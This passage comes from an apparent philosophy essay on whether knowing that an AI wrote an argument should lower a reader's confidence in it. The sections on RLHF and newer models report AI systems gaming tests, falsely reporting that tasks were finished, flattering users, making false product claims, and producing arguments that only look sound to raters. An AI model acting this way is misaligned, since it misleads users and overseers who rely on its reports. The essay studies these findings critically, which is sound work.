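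If they are right, then when people take a statement on trust, it matters a great deal what kind of thing produced it. Even if Burge's Acceptance Principle does cover language models, it gives way to stronger reasons for doubt, such as a poor record. Burge therefore gives little help to anyone who wants to ignore the source. Someone who thinks the source is irrelevant has to say that readers of an argument aren't taking anything on trust.

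### Why taking philosophy on trust seems wrong

Many philosophers think nobody should take philosophy on trust. *The puzzle of philosophical testimony* (Ranalli 2020) starts from a case in which an epistemologist tells you that knowledge is more than justified true belief, and you believe it because you trust them. Something seems to have gone wrong, although it would be normal to take a chemist's word about chemistry on trust.

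Alison Hills has given an influential explanation of a similar puzzle about morality. In her example, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has realized that it raises moral questions. She asks a reliable friend, who tells her it is wrong, and she believes it without thinking any further. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but Eleanor doesn't understand why. Someone who understood why could explain the reasons in their own words, draw the conclusion from them, and do the same in a new case, such as whether it is wrong to wear leather. Being told the answer by a friend doesn't usually give someone these abilities.

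In *The Puzzle of Philosophical Testimony and the Place of Understanding in Philosophy*, Gaultier (2025) also appeals to the central place of understanding to explain how people react to philosophical testimony. Allen agrees that we shouldn't believe philosophical claims on testimony, but suggests that this may be because philosophy doesn't aim at truth. *The testimony challenge against the possibility of philosophical knowledge* goes further and argues that testimony can't justify philosophical beliefs at all. Ranalli, by contrast, thinks the supposed rules against believing philosophical claims on testimony are either implausible, compatible with doing so, or mere customs of the discipline.

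Hills's explanation seems the most convincing, partly because it doesn't depend on philosophers knowing less than chemists. It also explains why people want to see an argument against free will rather than just hear that a good one exists.

But none of this supports ignoring the source. Suppose a student solves a problem and gets 42, then hears that the best student in the class got 17. The sensible response is to recheck the working and be less sure of 42 in the meantime. Ignoring the news would be foolish, but just replacing 42 with 17 would be a poor way to learn mathematics. The student is using a classmate's answer to judge how likely they are to have made a mistake, but they still want to see for themselves why an answer is right instead of taking it on trust.

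Readers of philosophy can likewise work through an argument themselves instead of taking the author's word for its conclusion, and still let the author's record affect their confidence in the result.

Some people think the source matters for a different reason. In Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Dan Kaufman argues that philosophy is more like literature than like a science, and will never produce a body of agreed truths. On his view it expresses the outlook and voice of a particular person, so the source of the ideas is crucial. One commenter replied that philosophy only seems to lack results because the questions it handled successfully, such as whether matter is made of atoms, became part of science. Another suggested that philosophers do accumulate results of a sort, such as knowing which objections each theory of mind faces. Kaufman may be right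 about why people value philosophy by other people, but someone who agreed with him completely could still think that a sound argument against free will would show that we have none, whether or not it had a distinctive voice.

### Schwitzgebel's evidence about evidence

Eric Schwitzgebel argued in July 2026, as quoted at length in Daily Nous, that an article gives evidence for a philosophical view, but readers also need evidence about how good that evidence is. He thinks that an expert human having written the text is some evidence that the view is worth considering, and would be even if a language model had produced exactly the same words. Publication in a leading journal is also evidence of this, because it shows that several experts thought the paper met a high standard.

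His main premise is that human experts "think differently and better than LLMs". Experts choose words in response to distinctions they may not be able to state, so their phrasing can be right for reasons they don't know themselves. He doubts that an author can get the same result by approving a model's draft, because it is easy to accept a word that is roughly right, and people writing for themselves work harder to find a better one. He doesn't conclude that philosophers should never use language models.

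Schwitzgebel says this evidence could help readers decide what to read, how far to trust an author on details, and how far to let an author's phrasing shape their own thinking. Readers decide what to read before they have understood the argument, so the source-irrelevance claim doesn't apply to that decision. Patrick Lin skips AI-assisted writing because he already has too much to read and because people can use AI to produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them. That may be a good policy for choosing what to read, but it doesn't help readers judge an argument they have already read carefully.

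Schwitzgebel's critics raised several objections:

- A commenter named Matt questioned whether human experts really do think better than language models.
- Dale Miller pointed out that publication in *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters any more whether a person wrote the paper. Another commenter argued that a journal's approval is just as weighty if the paper it approved was AI-generated.
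- Braham asked whether anyone would refuse to read a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because an AI had found it.

Matt's objection is about a fact that could change. If language models come to write good arguments more often than human experts do, Schwitzgebel's reasoning will favor the models. So his reasoning doesn't support valuing human work as such.

A commenter, Grumpy Logician, replied to Miller that published papers vary a lot in quality, even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than the referees. Miller agreed that he would rather read a philosopher he respected, but wasn't sure he should prefer a paper by an unknown human to one by an AI.

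This discussion took place before Alpöge released his and Claude's proof of the hypothesis in November 2026. Kris Rhodes replied to Braham that the real question was whether to read something that a computer *claims* is a proof, and his answer then was no. He expected that a real proof could be formally checked, as the November one later was, and he didn't think philosophy could be checked that way. His point is a good one, because people who say they would happily read a sound argument by an AI have assumed they already know it is sound.

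### A formula for the source's effect

The previous section's formula for the share of accepted arguments that are flawed assumed that the reader accepts every sound argument. A more general version shows how much the source matters. Here, let *p* be the probability that an argument from a given source is sound. Suppose that, after careful reading, the reader accepts a share *a* of the source's sound arguments and a share *b* (the false acceptance rate) of its flawed ones.

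These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured these rates for philosophy. Suppose a reader evaluates 1,000 arguments from a source with *p* = 0.7 and accepts 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the flawed ones.

1. Of the 1,000 arguments, 700 are sound and 300 are flawed.
2. The reader accepts 0.9 × 700 = 630 sound arguments.
3. The reader also accepts 0.3 × 300 = 90 flawed ones.
4. Of the 720 accepted arguments, 630 are sound, which is 88%.

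With letters instead of numbers, the sound arguments that the reader accepts make up a share *pa* of the total, and the flawed ones a share (1 − *p*)*b*. The probability that an accepted argument is sound is therefore

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose the same reader reads a source with *p* = 0.2 just as carefully. They accept 180 of its 200 sound arguments and 240 of its 800 flawed ones, so 43% of the arguments they accept are sound. If this source's flaws are also harder to spot, so that *b* is 0.6, the reader accepts 480 flawed arguments and the share falls to 27%. The next section considers why *b* might be high for AI-written text.

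| Share of flawed arguments accepted (*b*) | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 69% |
| 0.3 | 88% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 78% | 27% |

If the reader accepts at least some sound arguments, the source makes no difference only when *b* = 0, meaning that the reader never accepts a flawed argument. The source-irrelevance claim rests on this unstated assumption. When *b* is 0.01, the source makes a difference of less than four percentage points, and few people would ask about it. Readers may well be that accurate when checking a single application of modus ponens, but it is hard to believe that anyone is that accurate when judging a whole philosophy paper.

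The formula is easier to use with odds. If *p* is 0.2, the odds that an argument is sound are 1 to 4. A reader's acceptance multiplies the odds by *a*/*b*, which is 3 in the first two examples, so they become 3 to 4. For the source with *p* = 0.7, the odds start at 7 to 3 and become 7 to 1. The reader's acceptance is equally strong evidence in both cases, but the starting odds differ. For an argument from the weaker source to reach 7 to 1, the reader would have to accept only about 3% of flawed arguments.

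Miller was partly right about journals, since publication reduces the effect of the source without removing it. Suppose referees accept half of the sound papers they receive and one in twenty of the flawed ones, so their approval multiplies the odds by 10. If a paper comes from the source with *p* = 0.2, and both the referees and the reader accept it, the odds that it is sound are 30 to 4, or 88%. An unpublished paper from the better source that only the reader has accepted is just as likely to be sound. With equally strict referees, a published paper from the better source would reach about 99%. These figures assume that the referees' mistakes are independent of the reader's. If they miss the same flaws, publication adds much less.

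The source matters for rejected arguments too. When *b* is 0.3, about 3% of the arguments the reader rejects from the weaker source are sound, compared with 25% of those from the better one. It makes sense to reread an argument before dismissing it if its author is usually right.

The right value of *p* depends on which arguments it describes. Easwaran reported at Daily Nous that someone at OpenAI had told him about generating around 1,000 mathematical papers with AI in a few weeks. Several dozen appeared to contain correct proofs of open problems people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading. A reader who picked one of the 1,000 at random would need a very different *p* from a reader who was given one of those ten, though the same system wrote them all.

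Readers often don't know the source. A commenter in that discussion cited a study of 75,000 papers in which only 76 disclosed any help from AI. When Braham's colleagues tried to tell human from AI-written hotel reviews, they were right 53% to 66% of the time, although longer texts are probably easier. If a paper is equally likely to have come from either source, *p* is 0.45, and with *b* at 0.3, a reader who accepts the paper should be 71% confident that it is sound. Learning the source would change this to 88% or 43%. That is a good reason for authors to disclose how they used AI, even if journals keep judging every paper by its content.

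### Readers who are right

The formula treats readers like instruments with a known error rate. Some philosophers would say this ignores what matters most, which is whether the reader has reasoned well.

Higher-order evidence is evidence about how reliable one's evidence or reasoning is. In a 2010 paper, David Christensen gives the example of a medical resident who diagnoses a patient and prescribes a treatment. A nurse then points out that the resident has been awake for 36 hours. Christensen thinks the resident should become less confident, even though the nurse's remark isn't evidence about the patient's illness, and even if the diagnosis was exactly what the symptoms supported. To do this, the resident has to set aside the original reasons to some extent, because at full strength they would support the diagnosis as firmly as before.

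The formula also leaves out the reasons, because it uses the fact that a reader accepted an argument but not what the argument says. Tiredness would change *a* and *b*. Learning who wrote the argument changes *p* and may also change *b*, so even a well-rested reader with no reason to doubt their own abilities has to take the source into account.

Setting aside the argument may seem perverse, since the argument is surely the best evidence of whether it is sound. Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that when two people with the same evidence disagree, the one who judged it correctly doesn't have to give way just because of the disagreement. By 2010 he held a more moderate view, that people should take account of both the original evidence and the evidence about their reliability. He still thought the person who had judged the original evidence correctly could be justified in being more confident than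 the other.

Of the 420 arguments that the reader accepts from the weaker source when *b* is 0.3, 180 are sound and 240 are flawed. Kelly could say that a reader who properly followed the sound ones is entitled to more confidence in them than in the flawed ones. The formula gives 43% for each of the 420. Kelly seems right that the sound arguments support their conclusions better. But the reader accepted all 420, so they can't tell the sound ones from the flawed ones.

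The reader can do a little better than treating all 420 arguments alike. Some will have seemed completely obvious at every step, while others took some effort to accept. If the reader is rarely wrong about the obvious ones, they can use a lower *b* for those. This lets the formula allow for Kelly's point that the original evidence is sometimes strong enough to outweigh doubts about oneself, as with "A and B, therefore A", which anyone can judge without knowing who wrote it.

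Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that someone who has properly followed a proof can still know its conclusion after getting strong but misleading evidence that they made a mistake. On this view, a reader who has correctly followed a sound argument by an unreliable AI may be able to ignore the AI's record and still know the conclusion. But Lasonen-Aarnio thinks it is unreasonable to dismiss such evidence, because people who make a habit of it will also dismiss evidence that isn't misleading.

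Her view is compatible with the formula, which gives the success rate of a habit. Readers who always ignore the source once they feel they have understood an argument will do so in all 420 cases. They may have knowledge in 180 of them, but in the other 240 they will be just as confident for bad reasons. Telling them to ignore the source only when they are right would not help, because they think they are right every time.

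One could also object that, in standard probability theory, a rational person is certain of every logical truth, so a rational reader could seemingly never be unsure whether an argument is valid. For such a reader, *b* would be zero, at least for mistakes in logic. Easwaran discusses the same problem for prime numbers. Whether a number is prime follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, yet mathematicians are often unsure about very large numbers, and he doesn't think this makes them irrational. If it did, he says, a rational person could not do mathematics, because they would already know all the theorems. Philosophers have proposed ways to allow for such uncertainty, though he doesn't think any of them is complete.

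A reader who uses the formula will also be unsure about *p*, *a* and *b*. As with Hume's argument about self-doubt, this doesn't reduce their confidence to zero. If the reader thinks *p* could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.7, and that *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.3, the answer is between 43% and 88%. That range is too wide to be much help, and the reader can't find out what *p* is by rereading the argument.

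## Why an AI's mistakes may look right

Whether a reader notices a flaw in an argument depends on the flaw as well as the reader. Most people notice when a conclusion contradicts a premise, but few notice when a word changes meaning between two lines. If training leaves language models making more mistakes of the second kind, careful readers will do worse with AI-written arguments than they would expect from their record with other texts.

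### Training on approval

A language model first learns to continue text from a huge collection of writing. Developers usually then train it on people's opinions of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It works roughly like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. People compare the answers in pairs and pick the better one.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
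4. They adjust the first model so that it produces answers with higher scores.

This procedure measures only whether raters would probably prefer an answer, not whether the answer is true. That makes little difference when raters can recognize the truth, but when they can't, a wrong answer that seems right scores as well as a correct one.

Suppose a model writes 100 flawed arguments. Eighty have obvious flaws, which raters miss 10% of the time, and 20 have subtle flaws, which raters miss 90% of the time. If training removes every argument whose flaw the raters catch, 26 are left, 8 with obvious flaws and 18 with subtle ones. A new reader who misses each kind of flaw as often as the raters do would have accepted 26 of the original 100. The same reader will accept about 17 of the remaining 26, so the share of flawed arguments they accept rises from 26% to 65%.

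The reader is still better off, because they accept 17 bad arguments instead of 26. But if they judge by how easily they used to catch the model's mistakes, they will be far too confident.

It would be worse if the model learned to rewrite its flawed arguments instead of dropping them. If it rewrote all 100 so that their flaws were subtle, the reader would accept 90. So how many bad arguments the reader accepts depends on whether training mostly removes them or mostly makes them harder to recognize.

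Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on approval makes a bad habit more common. In an idealized version of the training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

(old probability) × *e*^(*βr*)

where *r* is the answer's score and *β* is how hard the developers push for high scores. A flaw that raters miss doesn't lower *r*, so training doesn't make it any rarer. If the flawed version also sounds more confident and scores half a point more than a careful one, then with *β* = 2 it becomes *e*, or about 2.7, times as common relative to the careful one.

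The researchers studied AI answers that agree with a user's mistake. For each factual question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the top-scoring answer from a large batch made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. Selecting answers by predicted approval therefore favored the truth on most of the questions, but these were questions with known answers.

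Bentham's Bulldog proposes having philosophers grade AI systems on their reasoning. This would also be training on approval, though with much better raters. The philosophers' approval would probably be stronger evidence if developers trained the model another way and used the grades only to test it, just as a teacher learns more from an exam that the class hasn't practiced.

### A 2024 experiment and its critics

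Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real readers. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They paid thirty-five experienced readers to judge the answers and ten students to judge the programs, using work from before and after the training. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten minutes for each program.

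After the training, people approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly any more correct. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, with a reward model made for the task | 41% | 65% |
| Stories, with a general reward model | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | 30% | 48% |

The judges used the full three minutes for the stories both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't being lazy.

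Before the training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which people easily noticed. Afterward, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. It backed them with made-up statistics or real passages taken out of context, and its mistakes about cause and effect were harder to spot. Faulty programs passed every test the students wrote for them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the models misled people much less.

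In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code for the story task cut the stories so short that about 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what was left. The reward model received none of the story text. The trained model could therefore learn little beyond how to sound right.

Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose during training from about half to about 70%. They tried this in only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the part with human judges. They agree that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that the experiment shows how strong that incentive is. Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the information out deliberately,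 because real raters don't have time to check a long text.

The critics seem right that no company would want to train a model on stories it can't read. But the original setup represents philosophy somewhat better than it represents reading comprehension. Someone rating an argument against free will can read the whole argument, but has no equivalent of the story to check its conclusion against.

### Newer models

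*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied small models trained to satisfy customers in an imaginary shop. When the models had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, they claimed that it did in 21% of cases before the training and 85% afterward. When their information showed that the product lacked the feature, the figure rose from 12% to 68%. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate which claims the models treated as likely to be true, and these estimates changed much less than what the models told customers. These were old models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, trained only to please, so the figures are probably much too high for a leading model today.

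But similar behavior appears in much stronger models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites the developers' own figures. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. These are extreme cases, but a philosopher could easily set an impossible task without knowing it. If we have free will, nobody can write a sound argument that we don't, so a model asked for one can only refuse or produce an argument that merely looks sound.

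In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), an economist asked leading models to check published proofs that contained errors. None of the models concluded on its own that a result was wrong. Gemini endorsed incorrect proofs and defended them with plausible but unfounded arguments. ChatGPT Pro was the best at the mathematics. The models could follow an objection well once someone had raised it.

Even correct answers can come with bad reasoning. For *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), experts with PhDs examined 300 solutions to hard science problems without knowing an automated checker's ratings. After correcting for how the sample was chosen, the paper estimates that the three strongest models took an illegitimate shortcut in about 37% of mathematics solutions, 22% in physics and 38% in chemistry. This may not matter much to a physicist who needs a number, but a philosophical conclusion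 is worth very little without a good argument.

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He thought AI systems were improving faster at making their work seem good than at making it good, especially where the work was hard to check. When he asked a second copy of the model to review the work, it often missed problems because the first copy's write-up had misled it. He also reported that the models hardly seemed to try on conceptual and writing tasks. This is one person's experience, mostly on unusually difficult tasks, and both models are now out of date.

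### What makes a bad argument convincing

Readers have weaknesses of their own that training on approval could exploit without anyone intending it. Here is an argument from a well-known experiment by Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard, published in 1983:

1. No addictive things are inexpensive.
2. Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
3. Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

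The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. They show only that some cigarettes aren't addictive, and both could be true even if cigarettes were the only addictive things. The table shows how often people accepted arguments like this one.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid | 71% | 10% |

Because of what psychologists call belief bias, participants accepted invalid arguments seven times as often when they found the conclusions believable. Psychologists disagree about whether a believable conclusion makes people reason worse or just makes them readier to accept an argument. Either way, a reader's rate of accepting invalid arguments is low for conclusions they find absurd and high for ones they already hold. A model that tends to agree with its users will mostly give them arguments for conclusions they already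 hold.

Readers also overestimate how well they understand things. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zippers and locks, then to write out step by step how each one worked. Average ratings fell afterwards from around 4 to around 3 on a seven-point scale. The drop was much smaller for things like film plots, which people have practice telling in full. Philip Fernbach and colleagues found in 2013 that explaining how a political policy would work also lowered people's ratings of their understanding, but listing their reasons for supporting or opposing it did not. That is a bad sign for philosophy, where readers usually test their understanding by going over the reasons. A better test is probably to close the text and reconstruct how each premise supports the next line.

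Good writing can be misleading too. Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh asked people to rate how accurately sayings described human behavior. On a nine-point scale, rhyming sayings such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" averaged about 6.2, while versions with the same meaning but no rhyme, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks", averaged about 5.3. The usual explanation is that when a sentence is easy to take in, people mistake that ease for a sign that it is true. The difference shrank when the researchers told people to separate the wording from the claim. Language models rarely write in rhyme, but they write smooth, well-organized prose about anything, including things they have got wrong.

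Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a related test with AI text. They showed high school graduates answers to difficult science and mathematics problems and paid them extra for correctly judging whether each answer was right. Half the answers were wrong. Some people saw only the answer, and others also saw one of four kinds of explanation.

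| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. That is a little harsh, since an argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by only 5. Each group had just 25 people, so most of these differences could be due to chance. But an explanation that helped people judge should have led them to reject more wrong answers, and these rejections clearly rose only with the two-sided explanation.

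*Phantom Evidence* (2026) points out that "this looks convincing, therefore it is probably true" is a good inference only if looking convincing goes together with being true. It argues that generative AI destroys this connection. Palod and colleagues' figures suggest that AI weakens the connection rather than destroying it, because every group accepted more right answers than wrong ones. But people who had seen an argument for an answer accepted it only about 1.3 times as often when it was right as when it was wrong.

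### Arguments chosen for their looks

A reader normally sees one argument and doesn't know how many others the author threw away. Suppose a careful reader resists 95% of the flawed arguments for some false conclusion. An author with a language model could generate 100 such arguments in an afternoon. If each has an independent 5% chance of convincing this reader, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The author then only has to find one that works, perhaps by trying them on similar readers or on another model.

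Choosing the most persuasive argument can help or harm. Suppose 80 of every 100 arguments a model writes are sound and 20 are flawed. If 10% of the sound ones and 5% of the flawed ones get the top score for persuasiveness, one in nine of the top-scoring arguments is flawed, compared with one in five overall. If the percentages are swapped, one in three is flawed. Shapira and colleagues proved the general result: picking the highest-scoring of many answers makes a fault more common if the fault is overrepresented at the very top, and you can't tell from the average scores whether it is.

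Lawyers also select their evidence, and jurors allow for it because they know which side is paying. A juror would learn very little from a brilliant closing speech if the lawyer could have argued the other side just as well.

Hilary Kornblith's "Distrusting Reason" (1999) discusses people who listen to a clever argument, can't find anything wrong with it, and still don't change their minds. Kornblith argues that this can be reasonable, even though it looks like a refusal to think. Clever people are good at rationalizing, which means reaching a belief for bad reasons and then sincerely constructing good-looking reasons for it. If we know that someone's skill would have made almost any position look good to us, our failure to answer their argument is evidence of their skill and only weak evidence for the position.

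Fantl's advice applied to readers who already know that the conclusion is false, whereas Kornblith's skeptic may have no opinion about it. The sensible response in that case is to leave one's opinion roughly where it was, not to believe that the conclusion is false. The danger is that people will use this advice as an excuse to ignore any argument they dislike. It is a poor excuse for ignoring a short argument, because nobody is skillful enough to make "P, therefore not P" look valid to an attentive reader. The excuse is much better for a forty-page paper on a subject the reader doesn't know well, written by an AI that would have defended any conclusion it was asked to.

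Language models often take whichever side suits the audience. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, repeatedly asked four models the same moral and political questions and kept the 145 on which each model's answers were stable. They then let the models choose a side to defend before a judge, whom they described as someone who would disagree with the model's usual answer. The models frequently switched to the judge's side, which they rarely did without the description.

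In the debates, the models won more often when defending their usual answers, possibly because the judge already agreed with them. The judge was another language model, and models trained on similar text probably give similar answers. It also picked the same side of a question in about 85% of repeated debates, whoever was arguing. The wins therefore don't establish that it is harder to argue convincingly for something one doesn't believe.

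When a different model compared individual arguments with their origin hidden, it rated the ones *against* the usual answer of the model that wrote them as clearer and more relevant. So there is no good reason to think that a model's prose gets worse when it argues for the side it would normally reject, though the comparison is worth repeating with human judges.

The largest experiment on people, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 language models about political issues. Training the models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and giving them the right instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but the changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

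### Human philosophers want to persuade people too

When a philosopher drops an argument because colleagues found its flaws, and submits the version that nobody could fault, they are also selecting for mistakes that readers miss. Referees reward papers that convince them. Philosophers can also argue for views they don't hold, and some do it very well. If this makes AI-written arguments suspect, one could reasonably ask why papers in philosophy journals aren't suspect for the same reasons.

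Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute admit that human research contains undetected errors too, but they expect those in AI research to be harder to find. They are discussing AI safety research, though several of their reasons apply to philosophy. One is that developers optimize models for approval much more heavily than a career trains a person to seek it. A philosopher may get a few hundred referee reports in a lifetime, while a reward model can score millions of answers. Another is that a model's mistakes may not resemble the ones reviewers have learned to look for. A third is that copies of one model share their blind spots, so a hundred papers by the same model may all contain the same mistake, whereas a hundred philosophers would probably make different ones.

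A 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues provides some more direct evidence of a difference. People took a quiz while either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer.

| Persuader | Success when the answer was right | Success when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 85% | 35% |
| Claude | 89% | 46% |

The model was more persuasive than the human persuaders for both right and wrong answers, but its advantage was larger for wrong ones. People went along with human persuaders 2.4 times as often when the answer was right as when it was wrong, but with the model only 1.9 times as often. Being persuaded by the model was therefore weaker evidence that the answer was right than being persuaded by a human. These were quiz questions, and the human persuaders weren't philosophers, so the gap could easily be different for philosophical arguments.

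Another study suggests, by contrast, that readers may miss more mistakes when they think a human wrote the text. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate how logical a series of news comments were, half of which contained a fallacy such as a hasty generalization. Everyone read the same comments, but with different labels. On a five-point scale, the fallacies averaged 3.35 when the label said a human had written them, 2.53 when it said an AI had, and 2.40 when there was no label. People also finished faster when they thought a human had done most of the writing, so they may have missed more fallacies simply because they relaxed. The AI label made people no stricter than having no label, which suggests misplaced trust in humans more than prejudice against machines.

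The other reply is that newer models make fewer mistakes, which is clearly true in subjects where people can check. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed the errors that an automated check had flagged in three sets of proofs by Claude Opus, and confirmed 26. New proofs fixed all of them. The same study classed 371 other proofs as taking a different route from the human version. Knowing the usual route and where people go wrong on it will help readers less with such proofs.

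Fewer mistakes can easily make up for mistakes that are harder to spot. With the previous section's figures, 43% of the arguments a reader accepts from the weaker source are sound, compared with 78% from the better source, even if the reader is twice as likely to accept a flawed argument from the better source.

This reply is weaker for philosophy, where developers mostly have to rely on approval. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the result, so developers can reward correctness directly. Greenblatt's forecast for Redwood Research in April 2026 reflects the same difference. He gave a 70% chance that the problems he had described would be greatly reduced within a year on the kinds of task he was working on. But he thought they would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree, a computer can't check the work, and judging an answer is not much easier than producing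 one.

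## How expert readers have fared with AI-written philosophy

A philosopher who reads an AI-written paper may recognize the AI's style, think the paper is good, or find a mistake in it. Each of these is weak evidence about the others. A reader may notice the style within a paragraph and still miss that "must" changes its meaning between two lines. Researchers have mostly studied whether readers can recognize AI text and how highly they rate it, and much less often whether they find its errors.

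### The Dennett experiment

The best-known test used the work of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who wrote for decades about consciousness and free will and died in 2024. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser took OpenAI's GPT-3, trained it further on Dennett's writings, and reported the results in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023). The experiment worked like this:

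1. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, and he wrote an answer to each.
2. They asked the model the same questions and collected four answers to each, without picking the best ones.
3. Readers saw all five answers to a question and tried to pick out Dennett's.

Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work identified his answer 51% of the time, well below what the researchers had expected but above the 20% that random guessing would give. Readers of philosophy blogs did almost as well, at 48%, while ordinary research participants did little better than chance. A person who recognized Dennett's answer to 39% of the questions and guessed the rest would also score about 51%.

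The experts had to decide which answer was Dennett's, not which was true or well argued. An answer can sound like Dennett and be wrong, and his critics would say that many of his own answers were wrong. So the experiment shows that the model could imitate him, but not that it could argue well.

Eight of the 25 experts (32%) chose an answer that, according to the researchers, contains a mistake. That is at least as many as guessing would produce, so the mistake evidently didn't deter those eight. But the experts' task was to find Dennett's answer, not to look for mistakes. Some of the eight may have noticed the mistake and assumed it was Dennett's, and the other 17 may have rejected the answer for unrelated reasons.

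GPT-3 came out in 2020, so a current model would probably be harder to tell from Dennett. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of how researchers use language models, still relies on the GPT-3 experiment when it discusses whether experts can recognize AI-written philosophy.

### Recognizing AI text in 2026

*A moral Turing test* (2026) describes more recent experiments in which people read justifications for moral and other choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one. They were right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. A short justification gives readers less evidence of who wrote it than a paper would, and philosophers might do better than other people.

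Recognizing the source with this accuracy helps only moderately in checking an argument. In the earlier example of a better and a weaker source, the reader had 71% confidence in an accepted argument. Learning its source raised that to 88% if it was the better one and lowered it to 43% if it was the weaker one. A reader who guesses the source correctly 75% of the time should end up at 80% after guessing the better source and 59% after guessing the weaker one.

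Software can do much better than this. Max Noichl of Utrecht University had often felt that what he was reading had an AI "smell" and decided to measure it. In *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* (2026), he used MELD, an open-source detector, to estimate that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved AI. MELD compares each small piece of a text with patterns learned from human and AI writing, then gives the text a score. The user decides how high a score has to be before the text counts as AI.

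Noichl set this threshold so that 1% of the material from papers written in 2021 and 2022 would count as AI. He used those years because ChatGPT only appeared in November 2022. MELD's developers report that, at a false positive rate of 1%, it catches 99.7% of the AI text in their own test collection.

He collected papers from two respected free-to-read journals, *Philosophers' Imprint* and *Ergo*, and from two large online archives. The sample contains nearly 12,000 papers published from 2021 onward, and the 12% is the figure for 2026. The collection he used for the largest archive had only about a third of the 2026 records, so later papers could change the result.

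Some of the 12% must be false alarms. If *x* is the true share of AI text, and the detector works as well on philosophy as it did in testing, then

0.997*x* + 0.01(1 − *x*) = 0.12

This gives an *x* of about 11%. Both error rates could be different for papers written in 2026, however:

| If the detector | True share |
|---|---|
| flags 1% of human text and catches 99.7% of AI text | 11% |
| flags 3% of human text and catches 99.7% of AI text | 9% |
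| flags 1% of human text and catches 80% of AI text | 14% |

The detector might now flag human writing more often if philosophers have picked up habits from the models they use. It might also miss text from the newest models, which Noichl suspects it handles less well than Pangram, a commercial detector, does. The estimate depends on the software and the threshold, as he says in the Daily Nous version of his post.

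Even if the detector worked as well as it did in testing, about 7% of its flags would be false alarms. That error rate is acceptable for a survey of the profession but a poor basis for accusing an author. Pangram, another detector, reports a false positive rate of only 1 in 10,000 but would have charged about five dollars a paper.

Noichl was looking for any text that a model had generated or processed. The 12% could include a paper whose author wrote every argument in Portuguese and had a model translate it, as well as a paper written entirely by a model. So the estimate doesn't show that models wrote 12% of the arguments.

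It also doesn't show how well referees did. A referee who recommended one of these papers may not have noticed the AI text, may not have minded it, or may have seen an earlier draft without it. We would need to know how many AI-written papers authors submit to tell whether referees are harder on them. If AI had written 40% of submissions but only 12% of published papers, journals would be accepting AI-written papers about a fifth as often as others. If it had written 12% of both, journals would be accepting the two kinds equally often. Noichl studied papers that were already public, so he couldn't tell these situations apart.

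### What 16 philosophers said and how they rated

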